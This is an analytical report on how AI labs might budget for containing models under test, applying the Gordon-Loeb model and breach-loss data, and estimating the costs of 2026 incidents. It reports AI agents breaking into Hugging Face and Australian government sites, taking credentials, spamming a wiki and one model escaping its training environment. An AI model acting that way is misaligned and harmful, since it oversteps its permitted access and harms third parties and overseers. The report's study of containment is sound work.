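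Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped the original model's assumption of diminishing returns. In one of Hausken's functions, the first dollars have little effect, the next ones have more, and returns diminish only after that, so a small budget may be worse than none.

Some containment measures probably depend on each other. A monitor prevents little if nobody acts on its alerts, as OpenAI found in June, and a person on call can do little without a monitor. Adding the second measure may therefore remove more risk than the first did alone. A lab should consider such measures as a package, because it might reject both if it judged each one separately.

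### Thousands of test runs

Gordon and Loeb assumed a single threat to each set of information. A lab may run thousands of tests, and how that affects its budget depends on how the damage adds up across them.

If a lab makes 10,000 runs a year, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a breach, and every breach costs $10 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year. With τ at $10 million, the best budget is $23 million, as before.

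Now suppose the first breach causes all $100 million of damage and later ones add nothing. This could happen if most of the harm is to the lab's reputation. The expected loss without further spending is still almost exactly $100 million, because at least one breach is nearly certain. But halving the risk of each run would still leave about a 99% chance of at least one breach, so the first few million dollars prevent almost none of the loss. If the runs are independent, the best budget is about $45 million, well above the 37% ceiling, and it reduces the chance of any breach to about 11%.

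A lab that fears one disastrous breach should therefore not rely on the 37% rule, even if each of its controls behaves as the rule assumes. Runs that share a network are also not independent, because one agent's discovery can help the others, as it did at OpenAI.

### A loss that spending can reduce

Gordon and Loeb treated L, the loss from a breach, as a fixed amount that spending does not change. But much of a lab's spending would go toward limiting the damage after an AI model has escaped. A faster alarm, for example, can greatly reduce the harm from an escape even if it doesn't make one less likely.

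Spending that reduces damage is easy to include in the calculation because the budget depends on the expected loss, vL. Halving the damage lowers vL as much as halving the probability does. A lab can define τ as the spending that cuts the expected loss to 37% of its initial level, whether the money goes to barriers or alarms. Lelarge's proof still works for this wider definition if no dollar removes a larger share of the expected loss than the dollar before it.

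It is harder to know what L is in the first place, as [data on ordinary breaches] can only partly show.

### Attitudes to risk

The calculation also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average result. For such a firm, a 10% chance of losing $100 million is as bad as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion, because both have an expected loss of $10 million. Most companies would consider the second risk worse if a $10 billion loss could bankrupt them.

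Gordon and Loeb acknowledged this problem. They excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national and public assets from their model, and noted that a risk-averse firm should spend more. How much more depends on how risk-averse the firm is, so no single figure can replace the 37% rule.

Some researchers have instead added measures of the worst case. In *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, Carfora and Orlando (2024) used value at risk, the loss that a firm has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding, such as 1% in a year. They argued that a budget with the best average result may still leave a firm badly exposed to an extreme event. A lab could start with the standard formula and then check whether it could survive the worst remaining losses.

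### Time and fixed costs

In the original model, the firm makes one decision and everything happens at once. It can't wait to learn more, and its protections don't wear out. But each new AI model changes a lab's situation and may affect v, L and τ together. Costs and losses also have to cover the same period. If a new network costs $30 million and lasts three years, a lab should compare roughly $10 million a year with the loss the network prevents each year.

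In a 2026 paper, Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou applied the model to threats that AI has made worse. According to the University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), they kept the model static but advised firms to update their estimates as new information comes in. A lab could follow this advice by repeating the calculation before it tests each stronger model. The advice doesn't help much with controls that take a year to build, because the lab has to order them before it knows which AI models they will contain. Other researchers have built time into the model. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), for instance, drops the assumption of a single period and allows for attacks that come in clusters.

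The original model also leaves out fixed costs because it assumes that the firm has a security team and can add to its work in small steps. A lab that needs a separate network has to pay for most of it before getting any benefit. In the worked example, a fixed cost of $20 million would bring total spending to $43 million, or 43% of the expected loss. The project would still be worthwhile, since the $23 million budget has a net benefit of $67 million before subtracting the fixed cost. If the fixed cost were more than $67 million, the lab should not start.

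Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension*, studied a similar problem in Japan, where the government plans to give companies star ratings for their security. A company has to spend a certain minimum to earn each rating. Under the paper's assumptions, the company does best to spend either the amount it would have chosen anyway or exactly enough to reach one of the ratings, because anything in between costs more without earning another star. A lab may likewise have to choose between a few complete designs, since half of a network barrier may be useless. In that case, it should pick the design with the lowest total cost.

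### An attacker that adapts

The threat in the Gordon-Loeb model does not react to a firm's defenses. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added an attacker who sees how strong the defenses are and decides how many times to attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of y attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^y. The attacker pays c for each attempt and gains G from a breach. The attacker gives up once s falls to 1 − exp(−c/G) or below, because attacking is no longer worth the cost. Ebel and Mitra call the security spending needed to reach this point the "Price of Deterrence".

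The best budget is often much higher than in the original model. In one of their illustrations, the defender's loss and the attacker's gain are both 10 units, each attempt costs 1 unit, and the initial vulnerability is 75%. Gordon and Loeb's first formula, with α and β both equal to 1, gives a budget of 1.7 units. But at that level the attacker would still try several times, and the defender's total cost would be 8.6 units. Deterring all attacks would cost only 6.9 units. Depending on the numbers, the defender may do best to spend nothing, enough to deter all attacks, or some amount in between, and a small change in vulnerability can change which of these is best.

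An AI model under test adapts too, but it is unlikely to give up for economic reasons. It doesn't pay for its attempts, and OpenAI's agents rarely stopped when their tasks were hopeless. A lab that expects to deter its AI models by making escape take more effort may therefore spend a lot and still face escape attempts.

However, unlike an ordinary firm, a lab decides how many runs these attackers get and how long each one lasts. It can also give the AI models less reason to look for a way out, for example by removing tasks that may have no solution. An earlier extension by Matsuura allows for this by letting spending reduce both the chance of an attack and its chance of success. Kanai and Matsuura built their extension on it. For a given rating, their formula for the best budget has the same form as τ·ln(vL/τ), before accounting for that rating's minimum spending. τ is smaller because each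 dollar reduces both chances.

### How errors in the estimates change the budget

Gordon and Loeb warned that there is no simple way to find the probability of a breach, but the budget grows only with the logarithm of the expected loss. Each tenfold increase in expected loss adds 2.3 times τ. If τ is $10 million, a lab with an expected loss of $100 million should spend $23 million, and a lab with an expected loss of $1 billion should spend $46 million. Misestimating the expected loss by a factor of two changes the budget by about $7 million. An error of a factor of a thousand, which is possible with the breach rates known so far, could change it by $69 million.

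Errors in τ are harder to correct for because they can push the budget in either direction. For an expected loss of $100 million, raising τ from $10 million to $20 million increases the best budget from $23 million to $32 million. The budget peaks at $37 million when τ is also $37 million, then falls to $31 million when τ is $60 million and to zero when τ is $100 million. A lab that discovers its controls work less well than it thought may therefore need to buy more of them or stop buying them, depending on which side of the peak it is on.

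## What do data on ordinary breaches say about the size of losses?

The Gordon-Loeb formula requires an estimate of the loss from a breach, and labs have had too few incidents to produce one. Ordinary organizations have had tens of thousands of breaches, and insurers, consultants and academics have been estimating their cost for two decades. Recent estimates for a typical or average incident range from $83,000 to $14 million. Much of this gap comes from how each study chose its incidents and whether it reports a median or a mean.

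### A survey, public records and insurance claims

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* gives the best-known figure, an average of $4.99 million per breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed more than 3,500 people at 602 organizations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The figure includes the costs of detecting the breach, notifying people, helping victims afterward and losing business. According to the 2025 edition, interviewees mark their costs on a number line instead of giving exact sums. IBM also warned in that edition that the sample isn't scientific, so a margin of error can't be calculated, and that it probably leans toward organizations with mature security programs. The survey leaves out very small and very large breaches, and the largest in the 2026 edition involved about 115,000 records.

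Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents, which Zywave compiled from public records such as company filings, lawsuits and breach notices. For 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million. One incident in 20 cost more than $32 million. Most incidents in the database have no loss figure, and the known losses are mainly direct costs, such as incident response and lost revenue.

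Sasha Romanosky of RAND, a US research organization, used an earlier version of this database for *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016). The study covered about 12,000 incidents from 2004 to 2015 and found that a typical one cost less than $200,000. For data breaches with a known cost, the median was $170,000 and the mean about $5.9 million. Insurance Journal (2016) contrasted RAND's low estimate with a 2014 Ponemon survey that put the cost of a breach at $3.5 million.

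The newest source is Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study*, which covers about 70,000 US insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Insurers paid or set aside money on some of these claims, and Verizon added the policyholder's deductible to estimate the full loss. Half of these losses were above $83,000, a tenth above $920,000 and one in 40 above $5 million. Verizon withheld the mean, saying only that it has seven figures.

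| Source | Basis | Period | Median | Mean | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Interviews at 602 organizations | 2025–2026 | – | $4.99 million | – |
| Cyentia Institute | Public records | 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14 million | 5% above $32 million |
| Romanosky | Earlier version of the same records, data breaches only | 2004–2015 | $170,000 | $5.9 million | – |
| Verizon | US insurance claims | 2019–2025 | $83,000 | Over $1 million | 2.5% above $5 million |

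### Why the figures differ so much

In Cyentia's data, the median incident cost $603,000, but the largest incidents raise the mean to 23 times that. The cheaper half of the incidents account for at most about 2% of all losses. A lab needs the mean to estimate its expected loss, because the median reflects only the cost of a typical incident.

IBM's average falls between Cyentia's median and mean, and the 2014 Ponemon figure falls between Romanosky's median and mean. This is roughly what one would expect from surveys that leave out the smallest and largest breaches, since omitting the smallest raises the average and omitting the largest lowers it.

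Larger companies also tend to lose more per incident. Verizon found a median loss of $38,000 for businesses with less than $25 million in revenue, and $283,000 for those with more than $250 million. Among companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, Cyentia Institute found a median loss of $2.2 million, and one incident in 20 cost more than $266 million. Cyentia's figures are a better starting point for a large AI lab than any overall average.

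Each source also leaves out some losses. Small incidents often never become public, and a loss below the deductible produces no insurance payment. An insurer's records also exclude any part of a loss above the policy limit. Even the large databases give a financial loss for few of their incidents. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used the database behind the Romanosky and Cyentia studies and had 111,253 incidents, but a known financial loss for only 5,789 of them.

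Relying on news coverage distorts estimates of breach losses the most. Cyentia compared its own records for 2024 with incidents that the company Feedly had collected largely from media reports. The median loss was $950,000 in Cyentia's records and $28.5 million in Feedly's. Journalists mostly cover large incidents, so estimates of the cost of AI evaluation failures that are based on news reports may also overstate the typical loss.

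### What a heavy tail does to an average

Losses have a heavy tail when a few extreme events make up much of the total. Suppose that 9,999 companies each lose $100,000 in a breach and one loses $10 billion. The average loss is $1.1 million, about 11 times what almost every company lost. A researcher who had seen only the 9,999 smaller losses would have estimated the average at $100,000 and found no sign in the data that the estimate was too low.

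Researchers often describe such losses with a power law. If m is the smallest loss that the law covers, the probability that a loss exceeds x is:

Pr(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

The number α is called the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. With α at 0.7, losses ten times as large are only about five times as rare, because 10^0.7 is about 5, so they add about twice as much to the average. Each further tenfold increase in size doubles the contribution again, without limit, so the mean is infinite, as it is for any α of 1 or less. Any finite set of incidents has an average, but that average tends to keep growing as the record gets longer.

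Cyber losses seem to have an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a 2024 review, cites studies that put their tail index between 0.6 and 0.7, and Eling and colleagues found an infinite mean in most of the cases they tested. The number of stolen records follows the same pattern. In the data collected for *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015), fewer than 10% of breaches accounted for more than 99% of the records. The paper also notes that with a tail index of 0.7, the largest breach should be expected to be 43% as big as all the others combined.

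Not every study finds that losses have a heavy tail. Daniel Woods, Tyler Moore and Andrew Simpson (2021) inferred the distribution of losses from the prices that 26 insurers charged, and found that a very lopsided distribution without a heavy tail fitted best. But insurers' prices reflect what they expect to pay, and policy limits cap those payments.

### Why past data may not give an expected loss

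*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that a finite record can't prove that a mean is infinite. In practice, losses have an upper limit, because a breach can't destroy more than exists. That limit makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on where one sets the limit.

The effect is large. In the following illustration, the smallest loss is $100,000 and α is 0.7.

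| Largest possible loss | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $270,000 | $3.5 million |
| $10 billion | $270,000 | $7.1 million |
| $100 billion | $270,000 | $14.5 million |

Past incidents would do little to show which row is right. Even in the last row, only about one loss in 630 exceeds $1 billion, so a record of 100 incidents would have an 85% chance of containing none that large. Such a record would look just like one from the first row.

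Using breaches up to April 2015, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette estimated that the largest possible breach would involve about 200 million stolen records, and they expected this maximum to grow by half in five years. But a 2013 breach at Yahoo had already affected nearly 3 billion accounts, about 15 times the estimated maximum and more than all the breaches in their data combined. Its full size became public only in 2017.

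Forecasts from heavy-tailed data have to be very wide to account for extreme losses. In mid-2018, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, predicted how many records hackers would steal in the United States during the rest of the year. Their median forecast was 0.5 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The actual number was near the median, which is consistent with a 5% chance of a much larger loss.

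The budget formula uses the logarithm of the expected loss, which limits how much an error in the mean changes a lab's budget. Moving from the first row of the table to the last multiplies the mean by about four. This would add about $14 million to the budget of a lab with a control cost scale (τ) of $10 million and an expected loss already above that. A risk-neutral lab can therefore still set a usable budget from a poor estimate of the mean, but it can't use that estimate to judge whether it would survive the worst case.

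### NotPetya and losses that spread

NotPetya shows how a single attack can cause extreme losses. In June 2017, attackers whom the US government later identified as the Russian military hid a destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The program spread by itself from machine to machine and soon reached multinational companies that did business in Ukraine. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others, although the main target was Ukraine.

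The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Andy Greenberg for a 2018 *Wired* article. The article lists losses for six companies, including $870 million at Merck and $300 million at Maersk, but doesn't explain how the White House reached its total. The six losses add up to about $2.3 billion, so outsiders can't check most of the $10 billion. Even if the true total were $5 billion, NotPetya would have cost as much as 8,000 incidents of Cyentia's median size.

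That total depended on how many other machines the program could reach and whether companies could work without them, and had little to do with the value of the information on the first infected machine. Verizon's data on insurance claims suggest that this holds more generally. Attacks on software that many companies share, or serious faults in it, made up only 2% of claims, but their median loss was about $253,000, three times the overall median. The worst 2.5% exceeded $100 million, and even these amounts reflect policy limits rather than the full damage. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, which covers extreme incidents that hit several organizations, the median cost was $90 million.

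*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 150 events with multiple victims in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. It used the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year, as a stand-in for the loss. Events ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare, which again implies a tail index below 1. Extending this pattern, the study estimated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in its data, costing about $200 billion, should happen once every 206 years on average.

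The larger events are rarer, but they cost the world economy more per year on average. A $2 billion event every 4.2 years costs about $0.5 billion a year, a $20 billion event every 28 years costs about $0.7 billion, and a $200 billion event every 206 years costs about $1 billion.

The last of these estimates, a waiting time of 206 years, is very uncertain. Its standard deviation is 621 years, and two distributions with thinner tails fitted the data at least as well. Henderson and colleagues also think a pure power law may be too pessimistic, because people respond to attacks. As news of NotPetya spread, companies that the malware hadn't reached switched off their computers by hand. That defense depends on someone noticing the attack and warning others, which sometimes took months in the AI tests that went wrong in 2026.

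### Are breaches getting worse?

Past losses are a poor guide if breaches are quickly becoming larger or more common, and researchers disagree about whether they are. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found no significant growth in the size or frequency of publicly reported US breaches over a decade. It attributed the impression of growth partly to heavy tails, because one enormous breach can greatly increase a year's total and people can mistake that chance event for a trend.

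Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette agreed about the frequency of large US breaches but not about their size. They found that the tail index for breaches of more than 50,000 records worldwide fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means the largest breaches were becoming more extreme. In 2019, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette revisited the disagreement with newer data, separating hacks from other breaches, such as accidental disclosures. They found that hacks were becoming both more frequent and larger. In *Data Breach Costs* (2015), Romanosky had told NetDiligence that hacks were increasing while the growth in data breaches was slowing.

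The results are different when losses are measured in money. Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades, but that the size of losses had not changed significantly. According to Cyentia, the typical loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to almost $3 million in 2024, but the 2024 figure comes from a fitted trend and is three times the median in Cyentia's loss records for that year. Verizon's claims show a smaller increase, from about $60,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, while US consumer prices rose by 23%.

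Some of these findings are compatible, because a breach can involve more records without costing more. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette cite an analysis in which ten times as many records cost only about six times as much. Disclosure laws also bring more small incidents into the public record, which raises the count and lowers the typical loss. *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), a literature review by Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme, described the growing frequency of data breaches as contested. The evidence that malicious attacks are becoming more frequent has strengthened since then, but it is still unclear whether each one does more damage, so a lab has little basis for adding a fixed yearly increase to its estimate of L.

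### What other firms spend

Companies often avoid these difficulties by looking at what others spend. A 2025 survey of security chiefs by IANS Research and Artico Search found that security took up about 11% of the average IT budget. Companies also change their spending plans in response to events. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), 64% of organizations planned to spend more after suffering a breach. In a follow-up survey, 85% planned to do so after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cybersecurity.

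Such a benchmark doesn't show what a company should spend, because two firms can have the same budget for opposite reasons. With an expected loss of $100 million, the best budget is $23 million both for a firm whose τ is $10 million and for one whose τ is $73 million. After spending it, the first firm still has an expected loss of $10 million and the second has one of $73 million, because the second firm's controls are much less effective.

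Simple comparisons of security spending and results across firms can also mislead. Woods and Böhme showed that they can link higher spending to more breaches. Firms that attract more attacks also tend to spend more, so security looks harmful unless researchers account for each firm's exposure to attacks.

It is also hard to judge whether existing budgets are sensible on average. Romanosky found that a typical incident cost about as much as a firm's annual IT security budget. If a firm has a 5% chance of a breach each year, the typical loss of $200,000 implies an expected loss of only $10,000, which would make that budget look far too large. With Romanosky's mean for data breaches, $5.9 million, the expected loss is almost $300,000, and the same budget looks much more reasonable.

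The 11% benchmark also suits AI labs poorly because much of a lab's computing budget pays for training and running models. Eleven percent of that budget could be an enormous sum unrelated to the risk from the lab's tests. A lab that followed the benchmark and doubled its training runs would have to spend much more on security even if its tests stayed the same.

### What carries over to evaluation failures

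The cost per stolen record in ordinary breaches mostly doesn't apply to evaluation failures. IBM's figures include the cost of notifying people whose data leaked and paying for credit monitoring, and IBM warns against using its per-record cost for breaches of millions of records. In the evaluation failures of 2026, models mainly took credentials, code and access to systems. A stolen password may be worthless or may open a whole network, so the number of items stolen is a poor measure of the damage.

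The frequency of ordinary breaches is also a poor guide to a lab's risk. Cyentia's model puts a typical firm's chance of an incident in the next year at about 9%, but that figure reflects outsiders trying to get in, whereas a lab's risk depends largely on the tests it chooses to run.

Response costs are more useful, because investigators have to trace an intruder and restore systems whether the intruder was a person or a model. In Verizon's data, the median cost of incident response was about $25,000, and the high end was around $480,000. A lab could treat these figures as a rough minimum for each organization its model breaks into. It would probably need more for its own investigation, which may involve reading thousands of test runs.

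Labs can also lose money to interruption, though the amounts will differ from those at ordinary businesses. Interruption appeared in only about 10% of the closed claims that Verizon analyzed but made up 22% of the losses. The median interruption loss was $90,000, and the worst 2.5% of cases approached or exceeded $5 million. Those figures mostly describe businesses that couldn't serve customers, whereas a lab may have to pause research while expensive hardware sits idle. A lab should therefore estimate its losses from its own daily costs and use the insurance data only as evidence that interruption is rare and expensive.

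The shape of the distribution probably carries over as well, at least when a model reaches something that many organizations share. Hugging Face and the public registry where one of Anthropic's models published a malicious package are both shared in this way, so losses from shared software are a closer comparison than the average data breach. Ordinary losses are an imperfect guide because they include ransom payments and privacy fines, and the models under test weren't trying to extort anyone. But the modest damage in the known cases is only weak evidence of a thin tail, because in the illustration with a tail index of 0.7, even 100 incidents would usually produce no loss above $1 billion.

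To estimate the largest losses, a lab could work through specific scenarios instead of extrapolating from past incidents. Henderson and colleagues describe work by Martin Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Gregory Falco (2023), who modeled how six extreme cyberattacks would spread through the economy and estimated losses between $0.7 billion and $35 billion. Other researchers' earlier scenarios had produced losses of 0.2% to 2% of GDP. A lab could do the same for the shared services its models might reach, asking who depends on each one and how long they could manage without it.

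## What did the 2026 failures cost, and who paid?

Almost every published figure for the cost of the 2026 failures comes from OpenAI. It has disclosed its daily spending on searching its old records, which helps in estimating a few other costs. The organizations its models broke into have published almost nothing about their own costs, so the best guide to those is data on ordinary breaches.

### The search through old records

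After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began checking its past training and test runs for other misbehavior. The records come to about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), AI systems search the records first, using roughly 7,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. This search costs more than $500,000 a day, or about $3 per chip per hour. Human investigators then spend between 45 minutes and several days on each selected case.

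The total depends on how long OpenAI has been spending at this rate. On August 5, its staff told a security conference that the investigation had already used 3 million chip-hours. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites three infrastructure experts who valued this at $4 million to $15 million, and uses about $7 million as a safe bet. The alert that set off the investigation came 17 days before the talk, so OpenAI would have needed about 7,400 chips running around the clock. It therefore seems to have used computing power at about the same rate at the start as it reported in the fall.

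The search was still running on October 2. At $500,000 a day since July 20, it would have cost $37 million by then. A more cautious estimate, counting only from August 12, is $26 million. By that date the search had found a break-in at an Australian government website. If OpenAI continued at the same rate until early December, the high estimate rises to $69 million.

Staff time is probably an additional cost, because $3 per chip-hour covers little more than computing. If investigators spent three days on each of 1,000 cases, at $2,000 a day, their time would add $6 million.

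Forlini points out that OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget. That is still a cost, because the chips could have been used for research. But not all of it is due to failed tests, since the search also covers training runs, and OpenAI would have paid for some of this reading anyway if it had monitored the runs as they happened. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that such monitoring "sounds like 101" for a leading lab.

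### The training pauses

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

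One way to price such a pause is to multiply the idle computing power by its hourly price. OpenAI hasn't said how many chips stood idle, but Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that it trained an earlier model, GPT-4.5, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The experts' valuation of the 3 million chip-hours implies a price of $1.33 to $5 an hour. Two weeks are 336 hours, which gives:

Low: 40,000 chips × 336 hours × $1.33 = $18 million

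High: 100,000 chips × 336 hours × $5 = $168 million

With 70,000 chips at $3 an hour, the pause would cost $71 million. Even the low figure may be too high, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work. If it used some of them to search the old records, adding the two costs would count those chips twice. On the other hand, OpenAI's training clusters have probably grown since GPT-4.5. Astra's hacking skills were also a reason for the pause, so the Hugging Face incident accounts for only part of the cost.

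Delayed releases could cost the company more than idle hardware. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a quarter, which is how much OpenAI's revenue grew between the first and second quarters of 2026. A two-week delay would then cost about $150 million in revenue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the next release to go ahead soon and the pause to affect later ones, so any such loss would take months to appear.

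The largest run was still on hold in late August, and its size isn't public. OpenAI then paused training again after a model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Outsiders can't estimate what these delays cost without knowing how much hardware they affected and for how long.

### Investigators, lawyers and the $1 billion fund

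OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other outside advisers early in its response. Their fees are unknown but probably small compared with the cost of the search. In Verizon's insurance data, even an expensive incident response costs around $480,000. The three-person review of the agents' behavior was also a small job.

Legal costs are harder to limit. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the incident. In late September, a public interest law group sued, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Axios, 2026). The suit asks the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says it has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). A court order restricting OpenAI's tests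 could cost the company far more than its legal fees.

OpenAI has also promised $1 billion to help defend essential services around the world, but counting the whole sum as a cost of the failures would be a mistake. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes subsidized access to its security models, training, technical support and partnerships. Access costs OpenAI less to provide than customers pay for it. Forlini cites a report that the company earns a 70% margin on computing power, and at that margin, $1 billion of access at normal prices would cost it about $300 million. The program may also win new customers.

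### What Hugging Face lost

Hugging Face had to stop the intrusion, work out what the agents had done and secure the systems whose credentials they had taken. It hasn't published what this cost. The only large figure is the $100 million worth of computing power that Delangue asked OpenAI for, along with a full public record of what the agents did. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27. Four days later, Delangue described "good conversations" with OpenAI, but *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) described it as unclear whether the donation would ever happen.

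The $100 million is a poor measure of Hugging Face's loss, because Delangue wanted the computing power to build new defenses for its whole community. Ordinary breaches suggest a much smaller loss, since only one in 40 US insurance claims exceeds $5 million. But the agents got so deep into Hugging Face's systems that the response alone probably cost as much as an expensive breach response elsewhere, so $0.5 million to $5 million is a reasonable guess for the loss.

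### More than 100 notices

By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity. Many of them may not have had a breach, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the owner meant the information to be public, according to TechSpot. The activity ranged from injecting commands into websites to leaving messages on public pages. OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

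The Australian cases show how much the notices differ. In June, a model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved internal files. Agents also reached non-public historical data on bushfires through a New South Wales government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. At several other government sites, the agents accessed only public information.

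Even so, a notice takes up its recipient's time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the one that Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, received on September 10. Staff found the email a day and a half later in an inbox for tips from the public. After the weekend they began checking the claim, analysts worked on it overnight, and on September 15 the agency confirmed the flaw. The incident then led to a government taskforce and a "rapid review" by several agencies.

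Recipients can't simply rely on the notice, either. OpenAI reported in its email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials. But in its public account on September 29, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that had trusted the email might have left stolen credentials in use.

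If 100 organizations each spent $25,000, the median cost of incident response in Verizon's data, the notices would have cost them $2.5 million in total. Organizations that found only public information at stake probably spent much less, and Services Australia probably spent more. OpenAI apologized to Australia and offered the affected agencies dedicated support and money for cyber defenses from its $1 billion program, but it did not name a sum as compensation.

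Some of the cleanup fell to volunteers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. A moderator tried to delete the pages by hand. At ten seconds per post, deleting them all would take about 47 hours of unpaid work, which wouldn't appear in anyone's accounts.

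### Irregular's tests and the software vendor

Irregular's tests led to break-ins at eight companies, or fewer if models from different labs attacked the same one. Eight companies would have lost about $0.7 million in total at Verizon's median loss of $83,000 each, or almost $5 million at Cyentia's median of $603,000. Some hadn't noticed the intrusion before a lab told them, which suggests little disruption, but they still had to investigate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and AISI also had costs from reviewing logs or rebuilding systems, and none has published a figure.

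JFrog, which makes the package mirror software, had to repair the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, and its customers had to install the updates. These costs are unknown too. The repairs also stop criminals from using those flaws against anyone who has updated. Companies often pay outsiders to find such weaknesses, but they normally agree to the testing first and can limit what the testers touch, which neither JFrog's customers nor Services Australia had a chance to do.

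### The two sides of the ledger

The table covers OpenAI's costs and what all the labs' failures cost outsiders. None of the totals is disclosed, and only the figure for the search is based on a published daily cost.

| Borne by OpenAI | Borne by others |
|---|---|
| Search through old records, to October 2: $26–37 million (estimated from a disclosed daily cost) | Hugging Face's response and rebuilding: $0.5–5 million (estimated) |
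| Two-week training pause, idle chips only: $18–168 million (estimated) | Responses to more than 100 notices: about $2.5 million (estimated) |
| Largest training run on hold, and the second pause: unknown | Companies affected by Irregular's tests: $0.7–5 million (estimated) |
| Staff time and outside investigators: unknown | Australian taskforce and government review: unknown |
| Lawsuit and official inquiries: unknown | JFrog's repairs and its customers' updates: unknown |
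| Lost trust and delayed products: unknown | Volunteers' cleanup work: unknown |

The estimated items total $44 million to $205 million for OpenAI and about $4 million to $12 million for everyone else. OpenAI's two largest costs came from its decisions after the break-in to search its records and pause training. A lab that investigated less would have spent less, even if its models had done the same damage.

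A lab estimating its potential loss, L, should therefore include the cost of its own response as well as the damage to its victims. Leaving out the response would have made OpenAI's loss look several times too small. The figures for victims are also less complete, because OpenAI can see what it spends, but nobody has collected the costs of more than 100 separate organizations.

### Compared with revenue and ordinary breaches

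OpenAI can easily afford the costs in the ledger. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, or about $74 million a day, according to figures that investors gave the press. The search cost less than 1% of one day's revenue, and even the high total of $205 million is less than three days' revenue. But OpenAI also had an operating loss of $12.3 billion that quarter, so it spent about $19 billion. The high total is around 1% of that spending.

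The failures look more expensive next to ordinary breaches. The search alone cost at least five times IBM's average of $4.99 million per breach. Cyentia's figures for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue are a fairer comparison, because OpenAI passed that level in the first half of the year. Those companies lost a median of $2.2 million per incident, and one incident in 20 cost more than $266 million. OpenAI's total of $44 million to $205 million is between those two figures and far above the median.

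This comparison is approximate because Cyentia's figures mostly exclude delays like a training pause. Without the pause, OpenAI's estimated cost falls to between $26 million and $37 million, still roughly 12 to 17 times the median.

### Trust and regulation

The costs nobody can measure could be larger than all the others. OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects the company's handling of the incident to affect the initial price. A 1% lower share price costs a company's owners $1 billion for every $100 billion the company is worth, and $1 billion is about five times the high total for OpenAI. But investors also care about growth, competitors and interest rates, so even after a sale, no one could tell how much the Hugging Face incident had affected the price.

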